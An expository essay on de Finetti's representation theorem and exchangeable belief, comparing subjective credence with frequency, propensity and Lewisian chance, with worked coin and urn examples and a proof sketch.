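# Chance, Propensity and Limiting Frequency Derived from Exchangeable Belief: De Finetti's Reconstruction and Its Limits

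## Credence, frequency, propensity and chance

Philosophers of probability ask what people mean when they say that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. Many philosophers and statisticians think the number describes the coin, or the coin together with the way it is tossed. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, thought it could only describe a particular person's degree of belief, and that there are no probabilities in the world apart from such beliefs. In the 1930s he published a theorem that seems to explain why other people talk as if there were. He showed that anyone whose beliefs about a series of outcomes have a certain symmetry must reason as if the outcomes had a fixed but unknown chance. Philosophers still disagree about how much this settles.

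Most people would say that a coin bent in an unknown direction has some definite chance of landing heads, that they don't know what the chance is, and that a few hundred tosses would give them a good idea. A person who believes only in degrees of belief has trouble with each of these claims. De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, insisted that my own degree of belief is not unknown to me. It is not fixed either, since it changes as I watch the tosses. And nobody tosses a coin to find out what they believe. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, observes that if chance were belief, almost all of science would become a branch of psychology.

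If an urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion, someone who thinks probability is only degree of belief can easily say what is unknown. The proportion is an ordinary fact, which anyone could check by emptying the urn and counting. A coin's chance of heads can't be checked that way. De Finetti drew this contrast himself, as Hintikka (1970) notes in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*. Yet people speak of the unknown chance of heads just as they speak of the unknown proportion of white balls, and physicists say that a uranium isotope has a certain probability of disintegrating within a year without seeming to report on anyone's state of mind.

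### Credence and coherence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. De Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who arrived at the idea independently in the late 1920s, both measured it by betting. *The subjective theory* (Gillies 2000) describes a version in which a psychologist asks a man to name his rate for a bet on some event, and only then chooses the stake and which side the man must take, so he has no reason to name any rate except the one he thinks fair. If you would either buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if a coin lands heads, your credence in heads is 0.6.

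Now suppose you would also pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands tails. A bookmaker who sells you both tickets collects $1.20 and pays back $1 however the coin lands. Philosophers call bets that guarantee you a loss a Dutch book, and call credences coherent when nobody can make one against them. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that credences are coherent if and only if they obey the axioms of probability. De Finetti's axioms leave out countable additivity, the rule for adding up the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events.

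Your conditional credence in heads on the second toss, given heads on the first, is your rate for a bet on heads on the second toss, with the bet called off if the first lands tails. On the standard account of learning, when you see the first toss land heads, that conditional credence becomes your new credence in heads on the second.

Coherence rules out very little. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), Alan Hájek points out that a subjectivist of de Finetti's kind has to tolerate someone who is certain that a particular sentence rules the universe, provided their other credences fit. Hájek thinks the subjectivist has nothing that does for credences what truth does for plain beliefs. This lack makes the idea of a probability that belongs to the world appealing.

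### Frequency and propensity

The frequency of heads in a coin's actual tosses is a poor match for what people mean by the probability of heads. The frequency is public and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If a coin has landed heads six times in ten, its frequency of heads is 6/10. But if probability were this frequency, a coin that someone tossed once and then melted down would have had a probability of heads of 0 or 1, however carefully it was made, and any coin tossed an odd number of times in its lifetime would be biased.

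Frequentists such as Richard von Mises therefore turned to the limiting relative frequency, the value that the proportion of heads approaches as tosses continue without end. This too looks objective, since it depends on how the tosses come out and not on what anyone expects. But because nobody tosses a coin forever, the frequentist has to ask how the coin *would* land if somebody did, and there may be no answer. The American philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), argued that there is none, because countless sequences might result, with countless different frequencies.

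A finite run of tosses, which is all anyone ever sees, puts no constraint on the limiting frequency, so a million heads in a row is compatible with a limiting frequency of zero for heads. The limit also depends on the order of the trials. Even numbers make up half of the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but reordering the same numbers as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place, makes the proportion approach a quarter. The frequentist must also choose a class to count in. A man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is counted among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and the frequencies do not show which class is the right one. Von Mises accepted that the probability of a single person's death has no meaning. Hájek replies that, by this standard, "probability of death" has no meaning for a billion people either, since a billion is still finite.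 The philosopher Jer Steeger describes a rough consensus in the field that hypothetical frequencies fail as an analysis of probability.

A propensity is a physical disposition of a set-up to produce an outcome. The American philosopher Charles Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", something like a person's habit. Karl Popper revived the idea in 1957, attached the disposition to the whole arrangement for throwing the die, and used it to make sense of the probability that a particular radium atom decays. Propensities count as objective for the same reason fragility does, since a glass is fragile whether or not anyone drops it or has an opinion about it. The standard objection is that the word explains nothing, and critics compare it to the claim by Molière's doctor that opium puts people to sleep by its "dormitive virtue", which just means its power to cause sleep.

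Propensity theorists also disagree about what a propensity is a disposition to do. In the 1950s, Popper held that a fair die has a very strong tendency to produce threes with a limiting frequency of one in six, which brings back most of the problems with limiting frequencies. Ronald Giere held that the die has a weak tendency, of strength one sixth, to land three on this throw, but then it is unclear why frequencies should match that strength.

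Paul Humphreys raised a more technical difficulty in 1985. A sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but a positive result has no propensity to have come from a sick patient, because a later event cannot cause an earlier one. The probability calculus supplies conditional probabilities in both directions. So either propensities do not obey the usual rules of probability, or some legitimate probabilities are not propensities.

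### Chance and the Principal Principle

Chance is a broader notion than propensity. It covers any probability supposed to belong to the world and not to anyone's beliefs. A propensity is chance understood as a disposition, but one can believe in chance, as Lewis did, without taking a view about dispositions. For him, a tritium atom has its chance of decaying this year whatever anybody thinks, and whether or not any other such atoms exist. Chances also change with time. Someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00, choosing each turn by tossing a coin, may have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. After some bad turns, that chance may fall to 26% by 11:30, and after some lucky ones it may rise to 78% by 11:45. Chance also differs from frequency. If a coin has the same middling chance of heads on many tosses, there is some chance of every possible frequency of heads, including frequencies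 far from the chance of heads on each toss.

What troubles critics is how anybody could find such a thing out. Lewis's starting point was that people already have firm opinions about how beliefs about chance should guide beliefs about outcomes, and he collected them in a rule that he called the Principal Principle. Let C be any reasonable credence function for someone who has yet to learn anything. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A, at a certain time, is x, and let E be any admissible evidence compatible with X. Then

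C(A | X and E) = x.

If you are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, your credence in heads should be 50%. It should stay there even if you hear that the coin's centre of mass is off to one side and that it landed heads on 86 of its last 100 tosses. According to Lewis, this evidence bears on the next toss only by bearing on the chance, so if you remain certain of the chance, your credence should not change. Remaining certain despite such evidence may be unreasonable, but that is a separate fault. Inadmissible evidence bears on the outcome in some other way. For example, once a reliable witness has told you that the coin landed heads, your credence should be near 100%, even though the chance just before the toss was 50%.

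With a bent coin you are not certain of the chance. In Lewis's example you have credence 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, credence 22% that it is 35%, and credence 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should be the average of these chances, weighted by your confidence in each:

(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62.

Each toss is evidence about the chance. If the coin lands heads, your credence that the chance is 80% should rise from 51% to about 66%, because that hypothesis makes heads more likely than its rivals do. Your credence in heads on the next toss then rises from 62% to about 68%. Besides the Principal Principle, the calculation assumes that the tosses are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) given any one hypothesis about the chance. This means that, under each hypothesis, every toss has the same probability of heads and no toss gives information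 about another.

Scientists routinely reason this way, and Schwarz does not object to the method, but he asks why it works if chance is a basic feature of the world. If God made a world with such a coin, she could set the chance of heads and then decide how each toss lands. Unless she set the chance at 0 or 1, she could choose any sequence of outcomes. Why should an even split of heads and tails make anyone confident that the chance is near 1/2? Lewis's rule licenses the inference, but it is a rule of reasonable belief and does not explain how the outcomes are related to the chance.

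Lewis's later best-system account ties chances to the pattern of events. On this account, chances are the probabilities in whatever theory best summarises everything that happens, trading off simplicity, strength and fit. Hájek's worry, which frequentists have long faced, is that a coin can land heads nine times in ten whatever its chance of heads, so the pattern of events may be a bad guide to the chances.

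### Exchangeability

The person who believes only in credences has credences about tosses, such as that the next one lands heads or that the next three land heads, heads, tails, but has no dial and no hypotheses about 35% or 80%. De Finetti asked how much of the above reasoning those credences can support by themselves.

Irene and Enzo assign credences to the results of three coin tosses, each heads (H) or tails (T). Irene gives each of the eight possible sequences a credence of 1/8. Enzo gives a credence of 1/4 to each possible number of heads, from zero to three, and sees no reason to favour any order. Three sequences contain exactly two heads, HHT, HTH and THH, so he divides the 1/4 equally among them and gives each 1/12.

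| Sequence | Irene | Enzo |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| HHT, HTH, THH | 1/8 each | 1/12 each |
| HTT, THT, TTH | 1/8 each | 1/12 each |
| TTT | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Both are coherent and have credence 1/2 in heads on any given toss. Both also have exchangeable credences, which means that each gives the same probability to every reordering of the same outcomes. Somebody who suspected that the coin tends to alternate would give HTH a higher probability than HHT, so their credences would not be exchangeable.

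Irene and Enzo differ in what they learn from the tosses. Irene treats the tosses as independent, so her credence about one toss stays the same whatever she hears about the others. After two heads she still has credence 1/2 in a third, and if she treats longer runs in the same way, her credence in another head is still 1/2 after a hundred heads in a row. Enzo's credence in a third head, given two, is his credence in HHH divided by the sum of his credences in HHH and HHT, which is 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4. If he also treats every number of heads as equally likely in longer runs, his credence in another head after a hundred heads in a row is 101/102, or about 99%. Irene's credences are exchangeable too, as i.i.d. credences always are, so exchangeability permits learning but doesn't guarantee it.

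De Finetti thought that statisticians had conflated the two notions by describing a case like the bent coin as one of independent trials with a constant but unknown probability. For the subjectivist, he wrote in 1951, the case involves no constancy of probability and no independence, only exchangeability. Enzo, for example, changes his probability for heads with every toss he sees. Hintikka was puzzled that de Finetti found the older description "nebulous", since de Finetti had explained plainly elsewhere that, for a subjectivist, "independent" means "devoid of influence on my opinion". But that account strengthens de Finetti's objection, because the tosses of a bent coin do influence the learner's opinion and so are not independent for the learner.

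Enzo reached 1/12 without mentioning chance. Someone who believes in chance can reach the same number by spreading credence evenly over chances of heads θ from 0 to 1 and applying the Principal Principle. Given θ, the probability of HHT is θ²(1 − θ), which averages 1/3 − 1/4, or 1/12, over all values of θ. Lewis's believer with three hypotheses also gives HHT, HTH and THH equal credence, about 11.7% each. Averaging over chances in this way always produces exchangeable credences. De Finetti's representation theorem shows the converse, that exchangeable credences over an endless series of tosses can always be written as an average over something that looks like chance.

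Which statements about chance, propensity and limiting frequency follow from exchangeable credence alone, and in what sense do they follow? Suppose Enzo's credences about an endless series of coin tosses are exchangeable. It might follow only that his credences have a certain mathematical form, the same one they would have if he believed the coin had an unknown chance of landing heads. Or it might follow that he is committed to an opinion about the tosses, for example that the proportion of heads is certain to settle down to some value. Or it might follow that the coin really has a chance of landing heads, or a physical disposition that accounts for the frequency, whatever anyone believes.

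## The representation theorem and its proof

Suppose that Enzo goes beyond three tosses and has exchangeable credences about the first n tosses for every n, however large. By de Finetti's representation theorem, there is then exactly one probability measure μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every particular sequence with h heads and t tails,

Cr(sequence) = ∫₀¹ θ^h (1 − θ)^t dμ(θ).

The left side is Enzo's credence in that sequence. On the right, θ is a number between 0 and 1, and θ^h (1 − θ)^t is the probability the sequence would have if the tosses were independent and each had probability θ of landing heads. The product has one factor of θ for each head and one factor of 1 − θ for each tail. The mixing measure μ spreads a total weight of 1 over the values of θ, and the integral is the average of θ^h (1 − θ)^t under those weights.

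If μ has all its weight at a few values, the integral is an ordinary sum, as it was for Lewis's believer with three hypotheses about the bent coin. Irene's μ has all its weight at 1/2, so her credence in any particular sequence of n tosses is (1/2)^n. If Enzo continues to treat every number of heads as equally likely, his μ is uniform, which means that the weight of an interval is its length.

Because there is only one such μ, Enzo's credences about tosses determine it, just as it determines them. We can work out his μ from his rates for bets on heads and tails, without asking what he thinks about θ.

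### The urn argument

De Finetti's first proof used Fourier analysis. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, credit a more intuitive proof to Aleksandr Khinchin, who published it in 1932. De Finetti repeated it in 1937, and Schwarz gives a short modern version. The idea is to treat the tosses as draws from an urn and then make the urn bigger.

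Take the sequence HHT, and let N be some larger number of tosses, say ten. Enzo doesn't know how many of the ten will land heads. Call that number M. Coherence requires his credence in HHT to be an average over the possible values of M:

Cr(HHT) = Σ Cr(HHT | M heads in N tosses) × Cr(M heads in N tosses),

where the sum runs over M = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N.

Exchangeability settles the first factor. Given that exactly six of the ten tosses land heads, Enzo has the same credence in every arrangement of six heads and four tails. So for him, watching the first three tosses is like drawing three balls, without putting any back, from an urn with six balls marked H and four marked T. The first ball is an H with probability 6/10, the second is then an H with probability 5/9, and the third is then a T with probability 4/8, which makes 1/6 for HHT. For any M and N, the same reasoning leads to

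Cr(HHT | M heads in N tosses) = M(M − 1)(N − M) / N(N − 1)(N − 2).

Enzo has credence 1/11 in each value of M from 0 to 10. Averaging the fraction over all eleven values gives 1/12, his initial credence in HHT.

The argument so far is finite. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, treats it as a theorem in its own right, the finite de Finetti representation. The theorem can be stated using N + 1 urns of N balls each, with no H balls in the first urn, one in the second, and so on up to N in the last. Picking an urn according to your credences about the number of heads, then drawing all its balls in random order, reproduces any exchangeable credence about N tosses. The unknown quantity is just the number of heads in those N tosses, which anyone could count.

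The rest of the proof turns this countable fact into θ. Each draw changes the odds for the next one, but only slightly when the urn is large. If 60% of the balls are marked H, the probability of drawing HHT falls from about 0.167 with ten balls toward 0.144 as the urn grows, and 0.144 is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, the probability of HHT in independent tosses with θ = 0.6. The difference between the two probabilities shrinks to zero as N grows, whatever the proportion of H balls. So if f = M/N is the frequency of heads in N tosses, then for large N Enzo's credence in HHT is very nearly the average of f²(1 − f), weighted by his credences about f.

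We still have to show that Enzo's credences about f settle on one distribution as N grows. Kirsch (2018) does this in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* by picking tosses at random. If we pick three times from the N tosses, allowing repeats, the probability that all three picks are heads is f³. When N is large, the three picks almost always fall on different tosses, and by exchangeability Enzo's credence that any three different tosses all landed heads is his credence in HHH. So the average value of f³ approaches his credence in HHH, which is 1/4. In the same way, the average of f^k approaches his credence in k heads in a row.

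| Number of tosses N | Probability of HHT when 60% of the N land heads | Enzo's average value of f³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1667 | 0.2750 |
| 100 | 0.1459 | 0.2525 |
| 1,000 | 0.1442 | 0.2503 |
| Limit | 0.1440 | 0.2500 |

The averages of f, f², f³ and so on are the moments of the distribution of f. On a bounded interval, the full list of moments determines the distribution, and if every moment converges, so do the distributions. Enzo's credences about f therefore approach a single distribution, μ. In his case μ is uniform, because the equally likely values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on fill the interval from 0 to 1 more and more evenly as N grows.

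Enzo's credence in HHT is the same for every N, so it must equal the limit, which is the average of θ²(1 − θ) under μ. With uniform weights, that is again 1/12, and his credence in HHH, the average of θ³, is 1/4. The same argument works for any other sequence, which proves the theorem.

It also shows why μ is unique. By the formula, the k-th moment of μ must equal the credence in a run of k heads. Determining μ takes runs of every length. Suppose Nina's μ puts half its weight at each of θ = 1/2 ± 1/√12 (about 0.211 and 0.789). She agrees with Enzo about every sequence of three tosses, including HHH at 1/4 and HHT at 1/12. They first disagree about sequences of four, where her credence in four heads is about 0.194 and his is 0.2.

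### Learning from the tosses

Enzo's credence in getting exactly h heads in n tosses is 1/(n + 1), and he divides it equally among all the orders in which h heads and t tails can come. That makes his credence in any one order h! t!/(n + 1)!, where h! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to h. To find his credence that the next toss lands heads, divide his credence in the longer sequence, with the extra head, by his credence in the sequence he has seen:

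[(h + 1)! t!/(n + 2)!] ÷ [h! t!/(n + 1)!] = (h + 1)/(n + 2).

Enzo's probability of heads on the next toss starts at 1/2. After 7 heads in 10 tosses it is 8/12, or 2/3, and after 70 heads in 100 it is 71/102, or about 0.696. The more tosses he sees, the closer it gets to the observed frequency of 0.7.

The formula is Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace famously used to offer odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow, after 5,000 years of sunrises. As Zabell points out, Laplace immediately added that the odds are far better for anyone who knows what governs the days and seasons. In 1799 the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier found that the same rule holds for draws without replacement from an urn of any finite size, if every composition of the urn is equally likely. A nineteenth-century historian called the agreement remarkable, and Zabell explains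 it by exchangeability. In both problems the credences are exchangeable and every number of successes is equally likely. These two facts determine the credence in every sequence, so both problems lead to the same rule.

De Finetti was more critical of the rule. He first presented the theorem at a congress in Bologna in 1928, in a paper now available in English as Alvarez-Melis and Broderick's *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"* (2015). In that paper he remarked that the rule was "frequently used (and even abused)", since it is exact only when μ is uniform, which exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee.

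Enzo got to 2/3 using only his credences about sequences of heads and tails. Somebody who believes in chance would instead treat μ as her credence about an unknown chance θ of heads and revise it by Bayes' rule. She would multiply the weight at each θ by θ⁷(1 − θ)³, the probability of the observed tosses given that chance, and then rescale so that the weights total 1. Starting from uniform weights, she gets the density 1320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Her credence in heads on the next toss is the average value of θ under the new weights, which is also 2/3.

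The two calculations agree for every μ and every run of tosses. Enzo divides one credence by another, and by the representation theorem this means dividing the average of θ^(h+1) (1 − θ)^t by the average of θ^h (1 − θ)^t. The believer in chance first divides by the average of θ^h (1 − θ)^t, when she rescales her weights, and then averages θ. So both of them compute

∫ θ^(h+1) (1 − θ)^t dμ(θ) ÷ ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t dμ(θ).

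The same holds for any longer prediction, such as that the next three tosses will land HTH, because we only have to put the matching factors of θ and 1 − θ into the integral in the numerator. So Enzo's credences about future tosses are still exchangeable after he has seen some, and Bayes' rule gives their mixing measure. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, stresses that the prior distribution over θ is a conclusion here, whereas Bayesian statisticians usually have to assume one.

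How much a person learns from the tosses depends on how they spread their weight over the values of θ. Irene puts all of hers on 1/2, so multiplying and rescaling doesn't change it. De Finetti proved in the Bologna paper that anyone whose credences don't change on seeing a head must, like Irene, treat the tosses as i.i.d. with a single known θ.

Shalizi (2012), in *Exchangeable Random Sequences*, works through a case between Irene's and Enzo's, in which μ puts half its weight on θ = 3/4 and half on θ = 1/4. Each head triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and each tail divides them by three. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the odds are 81 to 1 and the credence in another head is 61/82, or about 0.744. After 70 heads in 100, the credence is 0.75 to many decimal places, although the observed frequency is 0.70. More tosses at that frequency will never bring the credence down to 0.70, because μ has no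 weight there.

Some summaries of the theorem omit such cases. Zabell writes that whatever our prior beliefs, our inferences from past to future will be inductive. Serafino (2016), in *On the de Finetti's representation theorem*, similarly holds that the observed frequency will strongly guide the prediction whatever prior the observer has. De Finetti was more careful, showing that after a long enough run with frequency f, the weights concentrate around f provided μ gives some weight to every interval around f. Enzo's μ is uniform, so it meets this condition for every f, whereas Irene's meets it only for f = 1/2.

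Even Enzo can't learn from experience that the coin will always land heads. After ten heads in a row, his credence in an eleventh is 11/12, but his credence that the first hundred tosses will all land heads is only 11/101, or about 11%. For the first million it is about 0.001%, and for an endless run of heads it is zero. Critics of Laplace took this to be a fatal defect in any attempt to explain induction by probability. Zabell replies, rightly it seems, that the fault lies with the uniform μ, which gives θ = 1 no weight, so Enzo was certain from the start that the coin would land tails sometime. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys suggested in 1919 putting some weight on the endpoints. If a tenth of the weight sits at θ = 1 and the rest is uniform, ten heads in a row raise the credence that the coin will never land tails from 10% to 55%.

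### Where the frequency settles

Enzo can also say how far he expects the frequency of heads to drift. Compare the frequency in the first m tosses with the frequency in the first n, where n is larger. Let p₁ be his credence in heads on any one toss and p₂ his credence in heads on any two. If you square the difference between the two frequencies and multiply it out, exchangeability makes every term depend on one of these two numbers, and the expected value of the squared difference comes to

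(p₁ − p₂)(1/m − 1/n).

Enzo can work out how much he expects the frequency to change from just two of his betting rates, p₁ = 1/2 and p₂ = 1/3. The expected squared difference between the frequency in the first 100 tosses and the frequency in the first 10,000 is about 0.00165, a typical difference of about 0.04. However large n is, the expected squared difference never exceeds 1/(6m), so after enough tosses Enzo expects the frequency to stay about where it is.

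By the representation theorem, Enzo's credence about the whole series is an average of i.i.d. distributions, one for each θ. According to the strong law of large numbers, if tosses are i.i.d. with probability θ of heads, the frequency of heads converges to θ with probability 1. Each distribution in the average therefore gives probability 1 to the frequency converging to some limit, so Enzo's credence that it converges must also be 1.

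Only values of θ between 0.6 and 0.7 contribute to Enzo's credence that the limit lies in that interval, so his credence is the weight of μ on the interval, or 0.1. The same holds for any other interval, so μ is Enzo's credence about where the relative frequency of the tosses will settle.

Irene is certain that her frequency will converge to 1/2, as in the law of large numbers for independent tosses. Enzo is just as certain that his will converge, but before the tosses begin he regards every limit from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

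Credence 1 in a limit is still an opinion. Poirier notes that "with probability one" refers to the person's own predictive beliefs, and that the physical world may not conform to them. The step to infinite series also needs countable additivity, which de Finetti did not accept. Cifarelli and Regazzini state a version of the result that he could accept. For any margin of error, however small, and any level of confidence short of certainty, there is a number of tosses after which the person has at least that much confidence that the frequency will stay within the margin for the next k tosses, and the same number works for every k.

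### From coins to anything

Others had the idea shortly before de Finetti. Cifarelli and Regazzini report that the French mathematician Jules Haag defined exchangeable events at a congress in Toronto in 1924 and gave an incomplete proof of the representation. In the same year the English logician W. E. Johnson published a "Permutation-Postulate" that amounts to exchangeability. De Finetti arrived at the idea independently of Haag. After the Bologna talk he published a full memoir in 1930, and his long 1937 essay, *La prévision*, brought the theorem and its philosophical interpretation to a wide readership. He called exchangeable events "equivalent", and the word "exchangeable" came later.

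The theorem usually printed in textbooks differs slightly from de Finetti's. *La prévision* extends the result from heads and tails to quantities that can take any numerical value, but without requiring credences to be countably additive. *Interpreting De Finetti's theorem in the Category of Integrable Cones (long version)* (2026) remarks that de Finetti did not prove the modern form, because he rejected Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms, which modern authors use to state it.

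In 1955 Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage, working within those axioms, proved the theorem for outcomes of a very general kind. For rolls of a die, μ is a probability distribution over lists of six probabilities that add up to 1. For measurements on a continuous scale, it is a distribution over all probability distributions on the number line. Poirier doubts that the general theorem has much practical use, because hardly anyone can say how they would distribute their confidence over so many possibilities. In 1979 Lester Dubins and David Freedman constructed an exotic counterexample, which shows that the theorem fails without some restriction on the outcomes.

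*Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (2026) recounts that Hewitt and Savage also described the theorem geometrically. A mixture of exchangeable credences is also exchangeable, so the exchangeable credences form a convex set, like the points of a solid ball. The i.i.d. credences are its extreme points, the ones that are not mixtures of any others, and every other exchangeable credence is a mixture of them. Mathematicians have since found similar decompositions for weaker symmetries.

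### Premises and results

Lewis's believer needed the Principal Principle and the assumption that the tosses are independent given the chance in order to learn about the bent coin. Enzo needs neither, because the representation theorem implies that if he supposes the frequency will settle at θ, his credence in heads on any toss is θ and he treats the tosses as independent. He is uncertain about this limiting frequency and learns about it from the frequencies he observes. It therefore plays the same part in his reasoning as an unknown chance would for someone who believed in one.

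The derivation requires Enzo's credences to be coherent, and exchangeable for every number of tosses. His credence about the first few tosses must not depend on how many will follow, and he must learn by adopting his conditional credences. Countable additivity is needed only for statements about the whole infinite series. No premise concerns the coin's shape or weight, or how anyone tosses it.

The theorem can fail if the series is finite. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) gives a simple example in which somebody draws both balls from an urn containing one red and one black. The two possible orders each have probability 1/2, so the credences are exchangeable. But two reds are impossible, and so are two blacks. A mixture of i.i.d. draws can give two reds probability zero only if all the weight is at θ = 0, where θ is the probability of red, and then two blacks would be certain.

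Exchangeability is also a substantial premise. In the Bologna paper de Finetti applied it to coins, dice and roulette wheels, where he saw no causal reason for outcomes such as heads and tails to come in one order rather than another. He thought it unreasonable for a marksman's successive shots, because the man improves with practice and then tires. He also thought it unreasonable for rainy days, which come in spells, and for the days on which a neighbour shaves, which come at fairly regular intervals. De Finetti defined a random phenomenon as one in which the order of successes and failures "can only be attributed to chance", and the paper contains no hint of the view that chance does not exist.

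## De Finetti: unknown chances are a manner of speaking

By 1931 de Finetti was denying that objective probabilities exist. In an Italian essay of that year, translated into English as *Probabilism* (de Finetti, 1989), he wrote that no experience can prove a person's judgment of an event's probability right or wrong. He called a proposition objective if he always knew in which circumstances he must call it true and in which false. "The next toss lands heads" is objective in this sense, but "the probability of heads is 1/2" is not, because no results from any number of tosses would settle whether it is true.

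De Finetti denied that a thousand tosses would come close to settling whether heads has probability 1/2. The tosses produce one of 2^1000 possible sequences. If they are independent and heads has probability 1/2, all these sequences are equally probable, including the one with no tails, so the statement about probability rules out none of them. It makes a frequency of heads close to 1/2 practically certain, but practical certainty is just a very high probability. Repeating the thousand tosses many times and checking whether most runs have the right frequency doesn't help, since the runs together are one longer run.

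De Finetti thought that observations could conflict with a physical law but not with a statement of probability. Galileo's law of falling bodies implies that a bullet will follow a certain path, and if it doesn't, we can blame air resistance or doubt the law. But a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row without contradicting the theory of probability. He concluded that a sentence giving the value of a probability "expresses no fact, is neither true nor false, can be no hypothesis".

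De Finetti argued that statisticians can make predictions without hypotheses about unknown probabilities. On the usual account, if about half of a long series of tosses have landed heads, the hypothesis that the probability is 1/2 becomes very credible, and we therefore expect heads about half the time from now on. For de Finetti, we expect this because of how the coin has landed so far and our opinion that the order of the tosses is irrelevant. He considered that opinion the meaningful part of talk about unknown probabilities.

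De Finetti had already argued, without relying on the representation theorem, that unknown chances are meaningless. The theorem explains why people who talk about them still make sensible predictions. He described it as a formal justification of the ordinary method, "which nevertheless remains meaningless".

A comparison from the same essay suggests how he thought we could keep using the old language. The series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … has no sum in the ordinary sense, because its running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The Italian mathematician Ernesto Cesàro proposed averaging the running totals, which gives 1/2. We can safely say that the sum is 1/2 if we remember what we mean, but it is pointless to ask whether it *really* is. De Finetti thought it equally pointless to ask whether the chance of heads is really 0.6.

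### The urn and the coin

De Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) contrasts the bent coin with an urn of unknown composition. Hintikka traces the difference to de Finetti's remark that the frequency of each kind of ball in the urn is "an objective fact which can be directly verified". A person's weights for the possible compositions of the urn are credences about that fact. The mixing measure μ for a coin looks just like these weights, but on de Finetti's view the weight it gives to an interval of θ is not a credence that the chance lies there, because there is no such fact.

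We can settle a bet on whether between 60% and 70% of the balls are white by emptying the urn, but no series of tosses will settle a bet on whether the coin's chance of heads is between 0.6 and 0.7. Berkovitz points out in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti gave probabilities only to events that somebody could verify. If nobody can settle the bets, nobody can suffer a sure loss, so there is no way to tell coherent credences from incoherent ones.

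De Finetti later preferred to measure credences by a penalty, because a person facing a bookmaker may have reasons to hide their real opinion. The penalty is the squared difference between your credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A credence of 0.7 in heads gives a penalty of 0.09 if the coin lands heads and 0.49 if it lands tails. Nobody could work out the penalty for a credence about the coin's chance.

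Enzo can, however, bet that between 6,000 and 7,000 of the next 10,000 tosses will land heads. His credence in this is about 10%, almost exactly the weight that his μ gives to values of θ between 0.6 and 0.7. For practical purposes, this bet can replace a bet on the chance, and counting the heads settles it.

The strength of the contrast depends on what counts as verification. Hintikka wonders in passing whether the urn has to be finite, which is a reasonable question because nobody could finish counting the balls in an infinite one. He also disagrees with the philosopher Ian Hacking, who had cited de Finetti to support the view that it makes no sense to bet on general laws. Hintikka thinks de Finetti's results show precisely what it means for a subjectivist to bet on a generalisation.

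De Finetti called the notion of a verifiable event "often vague and illusive", and Berkovitz reports that he was willing to count highly idealised kinds of verification. This makes the contrast between an urn's composition and a coin's bias less sharp. If somebody burns the urn after three draws, nobody will ever count the balls, but the urn still contained a definite proportion of white ones. If it is enough that somebody could have counted them, a believer in chance may ask why an imaginary endless run of tosses couldn't verify the coin's bias. De Finetti could answer that we would learn only the run's own frequency from it. That frequency may have probability 1 of matching the supposed chance, but he had insisted in 1931 that probability 1 is not logical certainty.

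De Finetti also used urns to explain why some probabilities seem more solid than others. Suppose you know that half the balls in one urn are white. In a second urn, the proportion is either one third or two thirds, and you find these equally likely. Your credence in drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both urns, but it seems better founded for the first. De Finetti denied that it was any more objective. He said the two credences differ in how they would respond to new evidence. If you draw a white ball and put it back, your credence in white on the next draw stays at 1/2 for the first urn but rises to 5/9 for the second. He called this a difference in stability, and added that stability is always relative, because you could always learn something that would change your mind.

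### Treating a coin as fair

Scientists often assume that a coin is fair and its tosses independent, and say they will drop the hypothesis if heads comes up too often. De Finetti thought this was contradictory as a description of someone's credences, because a person who really regards the tosses as independent, as Irene does, learns nothing about later tosses from earlier ones.

He nevertheless thought the method useful as an approximation. Suppose Carla has exchangeable credences, with 99% of her weight on θ = 1/2 and the other 1% spread uniformly from 0 to 1. After 100 tosses, her credence in heads on the next toss depends on the number of heads as follows.

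| Heads in 100 tosses | Carla's credence in heads on the next toss |
|---|---|
| 52 | 0.500 |
| 60 | 0.501 |
| 70 | 0.659 |
| 80 | 0.794 |

As long as the frequency of heads stays within the range she expects, Carla can calculate as if she were certain the coin is fair and make almost no error. If heads comes up much more often, her opinion, which has been shifting slightly with every toss, will have shifted too far to ignore, but she won't have suddenly discovered that a hypothesis was false.

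### Does anything go?

In *Probabilism*, de Finetti describes a numerologist who gives probability 9/10 to the number 7 coming up in a lottery draw and 8/10 to the number 39. Coherence requires him to give at least 7/10 to both coming up, because his probabilities for each number failing to come up, 1/10 and 2/10, add up to only 3/10. De Finetti agreed that the man was crazy but denied that he was in error. He wrote that he would shudder at somebody who thought castor oil the most delicious drink in the world, but asked what it would mean to call that person mistaken.

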